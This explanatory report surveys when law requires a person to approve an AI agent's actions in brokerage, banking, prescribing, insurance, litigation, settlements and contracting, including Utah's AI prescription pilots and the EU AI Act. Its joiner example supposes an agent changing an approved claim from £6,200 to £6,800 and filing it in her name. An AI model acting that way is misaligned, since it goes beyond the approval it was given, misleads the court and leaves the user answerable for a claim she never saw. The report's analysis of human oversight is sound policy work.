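The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, sets binding rules for its member brokers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA said in a 2024 notice that its existing rules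 apply to AI as they do to other technology.

Some of those rules already require a person to review or approve certain actions. The reviewer is often a principal, which is a supervisor with an additional licence.

| What an agent might do | What FINRA's rules require | When |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same advertisement to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal's approval, with some exceptions | Before the firm uses it |
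| Place trades for customers | A review of the firm's transactions by a principal, which can focus on the riskier ones | Can be afterwards |
| Choose trades in an account where the broker has discretion | The customer's written authorisation, and the firm's prompt approval of each order | Authorisation before; approval of the order can be afterwards |

The first rule is very close to a legal duty to preview. If a broker's agent writes an advertisement for 500 customers, a principal normally has to approve it before it is sent. Trades can go ahead without this approval, although a mistaken trade can cost a customer more than a misleading advertisement. Share prices may change within seconds, while an advertisement can usually wait a few hours, and the market access rule provides an automatic check on orders.

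The rule on discretionary accounts requires the customer's written authorisation to name the individual who may choose the trades. It isn't clear how a broker could satisfy this if an agent chose them. It is safer to have the agent recommend trades and a named broker decide.

In 2026 the main federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The replacement excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it doesn't specify which of an agent's payments need approval. Banks still have to operate safely and comply with the laws that govern their payments and lending.

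Under guidance that the three agencies issued in 2023, a bank remains responsible for activities that it hands to outside suppliers, so buying an agent from another company doesn't transfer this responsibility. If a supplier's agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank may have a claim against the supplier, but it still has to answer to its supervisor.

If a bank knows very little about how a supplier trained or tested its agent, the FSB draft suggests extra controls, including more testing, limiting the agent to low-risk work at first, and stricter approval for certain actions. If these controls can't reduce the risk to a level the bank will accept, it may decide not to use the agent.

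## Who must approve an agent's prescription or treatment order?

An agent can prepare almost any drug order, but a person normally has to authorise it. US federal law lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and each state decides who can prescribe. Utah is testing an exception, in which software would eventually renew some prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. Hospitals have less choice about drug orders than banks have about payments, since a bank can mostly decide for itself which of its agent's payments need a person's approval.

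### One order, from draft to dose

Suppose an 81-year-old woman in hospital has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. An agent reads her record and prepares an order for apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 5 mg twice a day. The order then goes through five steps:

1. The record system saves the order as a draft, so the pharmacy doesn't prepare the drug yet.
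2. Software compares the draft with her allergies and her other drugs.
3. A doctor opens the draft, sees the drug, dose and timing, and signs, changes or deletes it.
4. Her signature makes the order active, and a hospital pharmacist checks it.
5. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, then gives her the tablet.

The third step is an approval gate with a preview. The warnings from the second step may appear there too, though doctors override many of them. After the doctor approves the order, it passes two more people who could stop it, which is not the case for most payments.

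The drug is a sensible choice, but the dose might be wrong. Doctors normally halve it if the patient meets two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, or having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is measured in the blood to check how well the kidneys work. This patient already meets the age condition, so a creatinine level of 1.6 would mean a dose of 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg. A good preview would show the latest creatinine result and its date next to the dose.

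Record systems can already hold orders this way. FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical data, has a field that marks a medication request as "draft" or "active", and another that distinguishes a proposal from an order. Software can save drafts the same way nurses and trainees do. Microsoft lists "conversational orders" among the tasks its Dragon Copilot assistant can automate, so a doctor who mentions a blood test during a visit may find the order waiting for her signature. An agent that prepares orders should have its own account without permission to sign. If it worked through the doctor's login, the record wouldn't show which of them had signed.

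Hospitals also use standing authority. Medicare's rules allow a nurse to give a flu vaccine under a policy that doctors approved in advance, after checking that the patient can safely have it. In an emergency, a doctor can give an order aloud and sign it later.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Suppose the patient goes home to Utah and her apixaban starts to run out. She could ask her doctor for a renewal or use Doctronic, a company whose software handled renewals for $4 each when its pilot began, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

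The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the process. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the label or pill bottle. The software matches the name, then checks Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses.

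If the patient's answers fit the software's guidelines, it prepares a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The pilot started with about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Despite the last exclusion, the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, even though the memo says that kidney tests are relevant to renewing it. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

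To make the pilot possible, Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for authorising these renewals without a licence. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relies on the software, though patients can still sue.

### When a doctor no longer reviews first

The signed agreement required doctors to review the first 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The state has since changed the rule, and doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each medication group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A group still can't advance without the office's approval.

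The new rule is much better, because under the old one, 250 renewals of cholesterol drugs could have ended prior review for blood thinners. But a group can still contain very different drugs. The original list put flecainide, a risky drug for abnormal heart rhythms, under the same cardiovascular heading as common blood pressure tablets. If these headings are the groups, 250 cardiovascular renewals might include only two or three for flecainide. The state has now removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

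In October 2026 Utah approved a riskier kind of pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage, and the law firm briefing *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) gives the conditions for moving to the next stage.

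| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels |
| Doctors review before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients, with two doctors reviewing each prescription |
| Doctors review everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
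| Required agreement with doctors | No figure in the original agreement | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a reason the software must not prescribe, such as pregnancy. The requirement to miss none is sensible, but a group of 100 patients may include too few hard stops to test it well. If only five patients should trigger one, an app that catches all five could still miss almost half of such cases in the long run.

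Nolla's agreement is also clearer about when to return to full review by doctors. The state says that a severe adverse event or critical system failure in a pilot of this kind must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and that doctors then resume reviewing every prescription.

After the first phase, a Doctronic renewal still carries a doctor's name, even if no doctor has read it. The state says such a renewal is approved "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." This is standing authority, much like the hospital's vaccine policy, except that software, rather than a nurse, assesses the patient.

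### What the first months showed

After five months, Doctronic's software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

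For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| The software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 thought it could have renewed |

The 65 renewals matter most for the later phases. If the software didn't improve, they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly sample of 5–10% would include only about three to seven of them. Patients might already have taken the drug by the time a doctor reviewed the renewal.

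This doesn't mean 65 patients would be harmed, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may well renew the prescription once it comes back. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported as carrying anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the pilot's official page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

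The 91% doesn't show how often doctors catch a bad renewal either. They judged each case from information the software had collected, so they could easily agree with it even if it had failed to ask an important question. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging because it suggests that some disagreement is normal variation between doctors, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. Planting some faulty cases would better test whether doctors catch bad renewals.

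Even 250 renewals without an error in a group could not rule out an error rate of 1.2%, so the state has a good reason to treat 250 as a minimum. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide separately whether to continue the pilot.

### The medical board's objection

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The signers argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessing the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

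Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah physician and legal scholar, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's software asks about new symptoms, but it can't examine a rash.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This is a fair answer for the first phase, but the later phases are meant to let software authorise refills by itself, which was the board's concern.

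The state's May memo contains a better defence. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, and covering doctors often clear a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each one. Some patients wait weeks for an appointment, and people who stop taking their drugs can also be harmed, so it would be unfair to compare the software with an ideal doctor. But the state also concedes in the memo that a patient's past results matter most in long-term illness, and Doctronic serves patients with long-term illnesses.

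Suppose, for example, that the woman on apixaban had a creatinine of 1.1 in hospital and it has since risen to 1.6. Her photo and the pharmacy records both show 5 mg twice a day, and she feels fine, so the renewal looks correct. Only the recent blood test shows that she probably needs half the dose.

One option in the memo was to allow renewals only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's medical record or the patient accepted a free video visit. This would have shut out some patients who have no regular doctor, perhaps the ones who need the service most. The memo instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to take one of these steps, while letting them refuse both.

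For apixaban and a few similar drugs, the memo proposed extra checks. The software would ask about bleeding before each refill and send any "yes" answer to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, a doctor would see the patient at around day 90, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. Requiring those results would probably reveal the problem with the patient's dose. The state's published list of later contract changes includes the removal of flecainide but not these checks.

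The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal claims. The slides for the board include updated liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a doctor the board chose will oversee its prescription reviews. This gives the board some say in the quality of the reviews. The American Medical Association still opposes AI practising medicine on its own.

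### When a doctor reviews the whole plan

Renewing a prescription is a narrow decision, but *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a doctor could supervise software through a complete consultation. The study used a version of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic system, that interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice.

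After the interview, AMIE writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reviews these on a separate screen and can edit them. The patient gets no diagnosis or plan until that review. The doctor remains responsible for the decision.

The researchers ran 60 scenarios over text chat, with actors playing the patients. They compared AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care doctors, all following the same rule against giving advice. In all three arms, a separate doctor reviewed the work afterwards. Independent evaluators didn't know who had done each interview.

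AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group. The final decisions after the doctor's review were also better in the AMIE arm. Reviewing AMIE's work took doctors less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

The researchers say that the study probably underestimates the human clinicians, who rarely take a history by text without giving any advice. Better final decisions also don't show that the reviewers were good at catching mistakes, since a doctor who approved every plan unread would still get better results when the plans were better. The study is good evidence for letting software prepare the work, but weaker evidence for relying on the doctor's review as a safeguard.

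A later study tested AMIE at a Boston teaching hospital, where 100 patients chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. A safety supervisor watched each conversation, and none had to be stopped. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. Every patient still saw a clinician, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether it would have been safe for a clinician to sign a plan remotely.

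Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to try the opposite arrangement, in which clinicians made the decisions and software warned them about possible errors. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with access to the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although patients' reports of recovery showed no clear difference. Similar software could check an agent's draft orders against the patient's record.

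### Software whose basis a clinician can review

Under US law, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, which may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
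- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent that drafts the apixaban order might qualify if it shows the patient's age, weight and creatinine along with the dosing rule, but probably not if it shows only "apixaban 5 mg".

An order usually contains a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific treatment fell outside the exemption. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance to say it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but the change makes it easier for companies to sell software that drafts orders.

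The exemption depends on whether the software is designed so that a doctor can check its reasoning. Exempt software doesn't become a device if the doctor skips that check and signs every draft after two seconds.

Doctronic's software doesn't seem to fit the exemption once prior review ends, because it deals with patients and no professional reads the recommendation before it takes effect. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. But Utah can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight points out that the federal prescription requirement and the FDA's authority over devices still apply, so the pilot partly depends on federal agencies continuing to leave it alone.

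The Healthy Technology Act would remove some of this uncertainty. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025 as H.R. 238. It would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it and state law allowed it to prescribe. The bill doesn't require a doctor to review the AI's prescriptions first, so any staged approach would have to come from the state or the FDA. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and hasn't become law. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

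### Insurance denials and therapy

About 40 states have passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. Some states have also reserved particular decisions for licensed people, including decisions by insurers. These laws are in force:

| State | What the law requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed professional must make any decision to deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
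| Texas | Automated systems may not make such a denial, even in part | September 2025 |
| Arizona | An insurer's medical director must personally review each such denial | July 2026 |
| Illinois | A licensed professional must review and approve any therapy plan that AI drafts | August 2025 |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of mental health care | July 2025 |

In California, an insurer's software can approve a scan on its own but needs a person's approval to refuse one. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a scan, while a wrong refusal could leave a patient's cancer undiagnosed.

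A licensed reviewer can still sign a denial without properly reviewing the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. To prevent this, Arizona's law requires the medical director to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A regulator could enforce this requirement more easily if insurers had to record how long each review took and how often patients won on appeal.

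Illinois comes close to requiring a preview for therapy plans, but it doesn't let AI conduct the therapy conversation. A preview would be hard to use in a conversation, since a therapist would have to approve every reply while the client waited. Utah is more permissive. Its 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and the Utah Department of Commerce is running a pilot in which Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, with doctors reviewing the early cases.

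## Who must approve an agent's court filing, contract or settlement?

A single doctor can usually authorise a prescription, but in legal work the right approver depends on the act. Suppose a joiner in Leeds fits shelves in a café that doesn't pay her £6,200 bill, and she uses an agent to recover the money. Whoever signs the court claim answers for its contents. Only the joiner can agree to take less than £6,200, because it is her money. If the agent also orders timber for her next job, the contract binds her business, so she or someone with authority to buy for the business must approve the order.

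A single "approve" button can't safely cover court filings, contracts and settlements. A solicitor may sign a client's claim but needs her consent to give up £1,000 of it. The client can make that concession, but she may not know whether the claim is legally sound.

### A law firm that runs on software

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide legal services purely through AI. According to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, the firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software writes the letters sent before a claim, prepares and issues the claim, and compiles the trial documents.

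The SRA says that Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only when the client has approved it. The joiner would therefore approve the letter to the café and, if that failed, the claim. She can check the facts well, since she knows whether the café paid £500 in cash last month, but she would struggle to check the law. She probably couldn't tell whether the agent had calculated the interest correctly or named the right company as defendant.

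Named solicitors at the firm are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. If the joiner approved a claim against the wrong company, the solicitors would still be responsible. Garfield's software also can't propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. This restriction matters little in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, which seldom depends on a precedent.

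The SRA described closer oversight of claims during the launch phase, a form of staged autonomy, but did not announce a number of claims or an error rate that would end the phase.

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports. Its client, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 from a hospitality business and defeated its counterclaim, for about £400 in Garfield's fees. Garfield instructed a barrister to argue the case. The firm says it has processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026).

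The trial is decent evidence that the documents were good enough for a county court, and that a client with a small claim can afford to take it to trial. But it is one case, and the totals don't show how often clients or solicitors corrected a draft before it was sent. That figure would be much more useful for deciding how closely to check the next 600.

### Who may run a case in England

Issuing a claim is part of "the conduct of litigation", which English law reserves for authorised people such as solicitors. Anyone else who conducts litigation commits a crime. For about six months, this rule seemed as though it might prohibit much ordinary delegation.

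In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff couldn't conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. The case arose from a claim for £50,000 in unpaid legal fees. The man who signed the claim was head of commercial litigation at his firm but had no practising certificate (Skelton, 2026, *A sigh of relief*). If the ruling had stood, it would have been hard to argue that a supervised AI agent could conduct litigation.

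The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026. According to the court's official summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), an unauthorised person may carry out any of these tasks for a solicitor who keeps responsibility for them and supervises properly. Some circumstances call for approval "before things are done", but in routine ones, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough. The judges left the details to the regulators. There will be no further appeal, according to Coupland's *Mazur* (2026).

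This is close to staged autonomy, but the case concerned human staff, so it applies to agents only by analogy. I think the analogy is fair for responsibility but weaker for reviewing only a sample of the work. A supervisor who reads ten letters by a clerk she meets every week learns something about how the clerk will handle the eleventh, but an agent can write ten sound letters and then make an odd mistake on a case that looks much the same to her.

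The ruling also doesn't help the joiner if she has no law firm. She may run her own case, but she can't delegate it to an unauthorised third party. Using software to draft the claim is presumably fine. A company takes a greater legal risk if its agent files the claim and then runs it for her. Earlier cases depended on whether the helper did mechanical tasks or took on responsibility for the litigation, which the courts treat as a question of fact and degree.

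### AI in English court documents

England has no special rule yet for court documents that an agent drafts. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, consulted on the subject in February 2026. It published its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The recommendations bind nobody until the committee that writes the court rules adopts them.

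For claims and written arguments, the Civil Justice Council would require a specific legal professional to take responsibility for each document, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). It wouldn't require anyone to declare that AI helped. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), explains why. AI is becoming so integrated into legal software that lawyers may struggle to say where they used it. Declarations could also lead to more questions and delays, and naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

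Some American courts have taken the opposite approach. The Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also asks which passages the AI wrote and requires a certificate that every citation is accurate. The certificate seems to me the useful part. A judge learns very little from a notice that nearly everyone has to give, and TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) cites a survey in which 94% of UK legal professionals used AI for legal work.

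Witness statements are different, because a witness's approval can't fix a statement whose substance came from AI. The council wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Suppose the café's manager gives an agent some notes about the shelves, and it returns an account in which the delay "caused" a loss of trade. He reads it, agrees with it and signs. He previewed the exact document he signed, but the causal claim came from the software. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* makes the same point with a similar example.

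Judges can already discount witness statements prepared with AI. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), two witnesses said they had used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation, but they didn't provide their first drafts. According to Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI*, the court gave their statements less weight.

Garfield may have to change how it works if the proposal becomes a rule, since its software helped prepare the witness statements for the trial it won. But many of the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply to small claims, so the effect on Garfield depends largely on where the committee puts the new rule.

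### What an American signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion, or the party herself if she has no lawyer. By presenting the document, the signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it
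- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation
- its denials of the other side's facts are justified

A judge can fine a signer who hasn't made that inquiry. The other side must give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document before asking the judge for sanctions.

Rule 11 requires a person to certify a court filing, so an agent can draft and even transmit a motion but can't certify it. The rule doesn't make the signer read the document, but it makes her answerable if she should have read it and didn't.

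In January 2025, lawyers for the family in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a case about a hoverboard that allegedly caused a house fire, filed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. One lawyer had used his firm's AI tool to add them, and two others had their names on the motion without having read it. The federal judge in Wyoming removed the first lawyer from the case and fined him $3,000. She fined the other two $1,000 each, because a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check a filing.

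Three people signed the motion, but in effect no one reviewed it. Eight of its nine citations matched no real case. Looking up all nine in a legal database takes a few minutes, and ordinary software could have found the errors. A record of those searches would give a court better evidence of review than a third signature. Large firms have made similar mistakes. Legal Cheek reports that a London court criticised Pinsent Masons in May 2026 over false submissions based on AI, a month after the US firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged AI errors in a filing.

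According to the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512*, from July 2024, how much of an AI tool's work a lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts needn't read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller batch and found the summaries accurate. The opinion is advice on the association's model rules of conduct, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

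That is reasonable, but the size of the batch matters. By the formula for clean records, 50 accurate summaries rule out only error rates above about 6%. A set of 2,000 contracts could still have about 120 wrong summaries, possibly including the one for the contract in dispute.

### The client decides whether to settle

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2, "A lawyer shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter." The lawyer controls much of how the case is argued, but has to bring any settlement offer to the client. An agent working for the lawyer can have no more authority than the lawyer, so it can't settle a case unless the client has decided to.

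The official comments on the model rules let a client give her lawyer standing authority by saying in advance which offers she would accept or reject. The lawyer can rely on this authority unless circumstances change materially, and the client can withdraw it at any time.

An agent could easily apply a client's settlement instruction too literally. Suppose an American client authorises any settlement of at least $5,500, and the other side offers $5,600 in 36 monthly instalments. A program that checks only the total would accept. At an interest rate of 8%, those instalments are worth about $4,960 today, before allowing for the chance that the payments stop. The offer might also contain a confidentiality clause or require the client to give up a separate claim. Her instruction should therefore specify when the money must arrive and what she will give up in return, and the agent should refer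 any offer with an unfamiliar term back to her.

*Formal Opinion 512* also says that lawyers may not leave it to AI tools alone to negotiate a client's claims, even with the client's permission. An agent can work out a counteroffer and draft the email, but a lawyer has to exercise some judgement over it.

When one lawyer settles for several clients together, the model rules nearly require a preview. Each client must consent in a signed document after the lawyer has disclosed all the claims involved and each person's part in the settlement. A general permission signed at the start of the case wouldn't contain those details.

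### When an agent makes a contract

A contract can be binding in the United States without anyone reviewing it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, also protects contracts formed by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

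As an exception, Section 10 of the uniform act lets a person avoid the result of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The person must also notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

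Suppose a homeowner in Ohio wants 10 sheets of plywood at $60 each but types "100" to a lumber yard's ordering agent. If the agent places the order at once, she can probably cancel it, and the yard loses a $6,000 sale and perhaps the cost of delivery. If the agent first shows her "100 sheets, $6,000" and lets her change the number, she loses this right to cancel. The yard therefore has a financial reason to offer the kind of correction step that EU sellers must provide. This incentive is flawed because the yard benefits whether or not she reads the screen, so a cramped display that people click through may protect it just as well as a clear one.

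The exception also may not protect a homeowner who uses an agent of her own, because it covers an error "made by the individual". If she asks for 10 sheets and her agent orders 100, she hasn't made the error, and the contract may be between two electronic agents. She could argue that her agent is only a tool, like a keyboard, so its error counts as hers. Otherwise she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps her only if the yard had reason to know something was wrong or if holding her to the deal would be grossly unfair. People who shop through agents could therefore have less protection than people who type their own orders, and this section gives the company behind the buyer's agent no reason to show her a preview.

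The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 with systems such as AI agents in mind. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result surprises them. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

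| What goes wrong | Section 10 of the US uniform act | Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner types 100 for 10, and the yard's agent shows no preview | She can probably cancel | Doesn't fit, since no automated system misbehaved |
| She types 100 for 10 and confirms it on a preview | This protection is gone | Doesn't fit |
| Her agent orders 100 for 10 | Probably doesn't apply | The yard can probably rely on the order, which looks normal |
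| Her agent offers $600 a sheet for $60 plywood | Probably doesn't apply | The yard probably can't rely on it |

The American test depends on how the seller designed its software, while the model law depends on what the other side should have noticed. A seller can show that it offered a preview, but what it "should have known" about an odd order is easier to dispute. The buyer's agent could narrow that dispute by sending her approved limits with each order. A yard that had received a limit of 20 sheets would struggle to claim that an order for 100 looked normal.

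### One changed figure

Suppose the joiner's agent drafts the claim against the café for £6,200, and she reads and approves it at 10:00. At 10:10 the agent finds another invoice in her folder, for £600 that the café has already paid, and raises the total to £6,800. It files that version with her name under the statement of truth, the formal declaration that the facts in an English claim are true.

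The joiner approved the claim before the figure was changed. She could face contempt of court proceedings only if she did not honestly believe what she verified, which seems unlikely because she never saw the new figure. She would still have to explain how her name came to be on the changed claim, and her best evidence would be a log showing both versions. If she used a firm like Garfield, its named solicitors would be accountable for the error.

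She can correct the claim without permission until it reaches the café. After that, she needs the café's written consent or the court's permission. The delay could matter because if the café doesn't respond in time, the court can enter judgment for the full £6,800 without a judge looking at the invoices.

The same kind of change is harder to correct in a settlement or a contract, where the other side's acceptance can complete the deal:

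| She approves | The agent sends | Where that leaves her in England |
|---|---|---|
| A claim for £6,200 | A claim for £6,800 | She can correct it, if somebody notices in time |
| An offer to settle for £5,500 | An offer to settle for £5,000, which the café accepts | If it came from her solicitors, it probably binds her, and she would have to recover the £500 from them |
| A timber order for £4,200 | An order for £4,800, which the seller accepts | It probably binds her, unless the seller knew or should have known of the mistake |

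In an English case, the settlement probably binds the client even if she privately set a limit, because the other side can usually rely on a solicitor's apparent authority to settle. American states differ, and many won't enforce a settlement the client didn't authorise.

In a US federal court, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if the lawyer's name is on it and the lawyer authorised it. If she authorised the first version and the agent filed the one with the changed claim, it isn't clear that she signed the filing. Arguing this would hardly help her, since she would be admitting that an agent could file from her account without her approval.

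Tying the approval to the exact document, as the fingerprint does for payments, would have blocked the £6,800 version and sent it back to the joiner. The fingerprint has to cover everything the court receives, including the web form often used for English money claims. Otherwise, an agent could attach the approved document unchanged and still type £6,800 into the amount box. The safest order is to fill in the form, lock it together with its attachments, and then ask for the signature.

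## Should the law require previews for every high-stakes action?

The rules on payments, prescriptions and court filings each require someone to approve particular acts. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to require a preview of every high-stakes action an agent takes, and none of the main proposals would require one. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but not a preview of every such action.

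### What the AI Act means by oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use (Article 14). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

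A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor a credit-scoring system and overrule it when necessary, without approving each score. The Act requires prior approval only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Lawmakers evidently chose not to extend this requirement to other uses.

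Most of the actions in the earlier examples fall outside the high-risk category altogether:

| Field | Uses the Act treats as high-risk | Agent actions that usually fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Judging a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud; assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Paying an invoice, refunding a customer, buying concert tickets |
| Medicine | Medical devices that need outside certification; emergency triage; deciding who qualifies for public healthcare | Booking an appointment, passing a refill request to a doctor |
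| Law | Helping a court or a dispute-resolution body interpret facts and apply the law | Filing a claim for one side, ordering timber, making a settlement offer |

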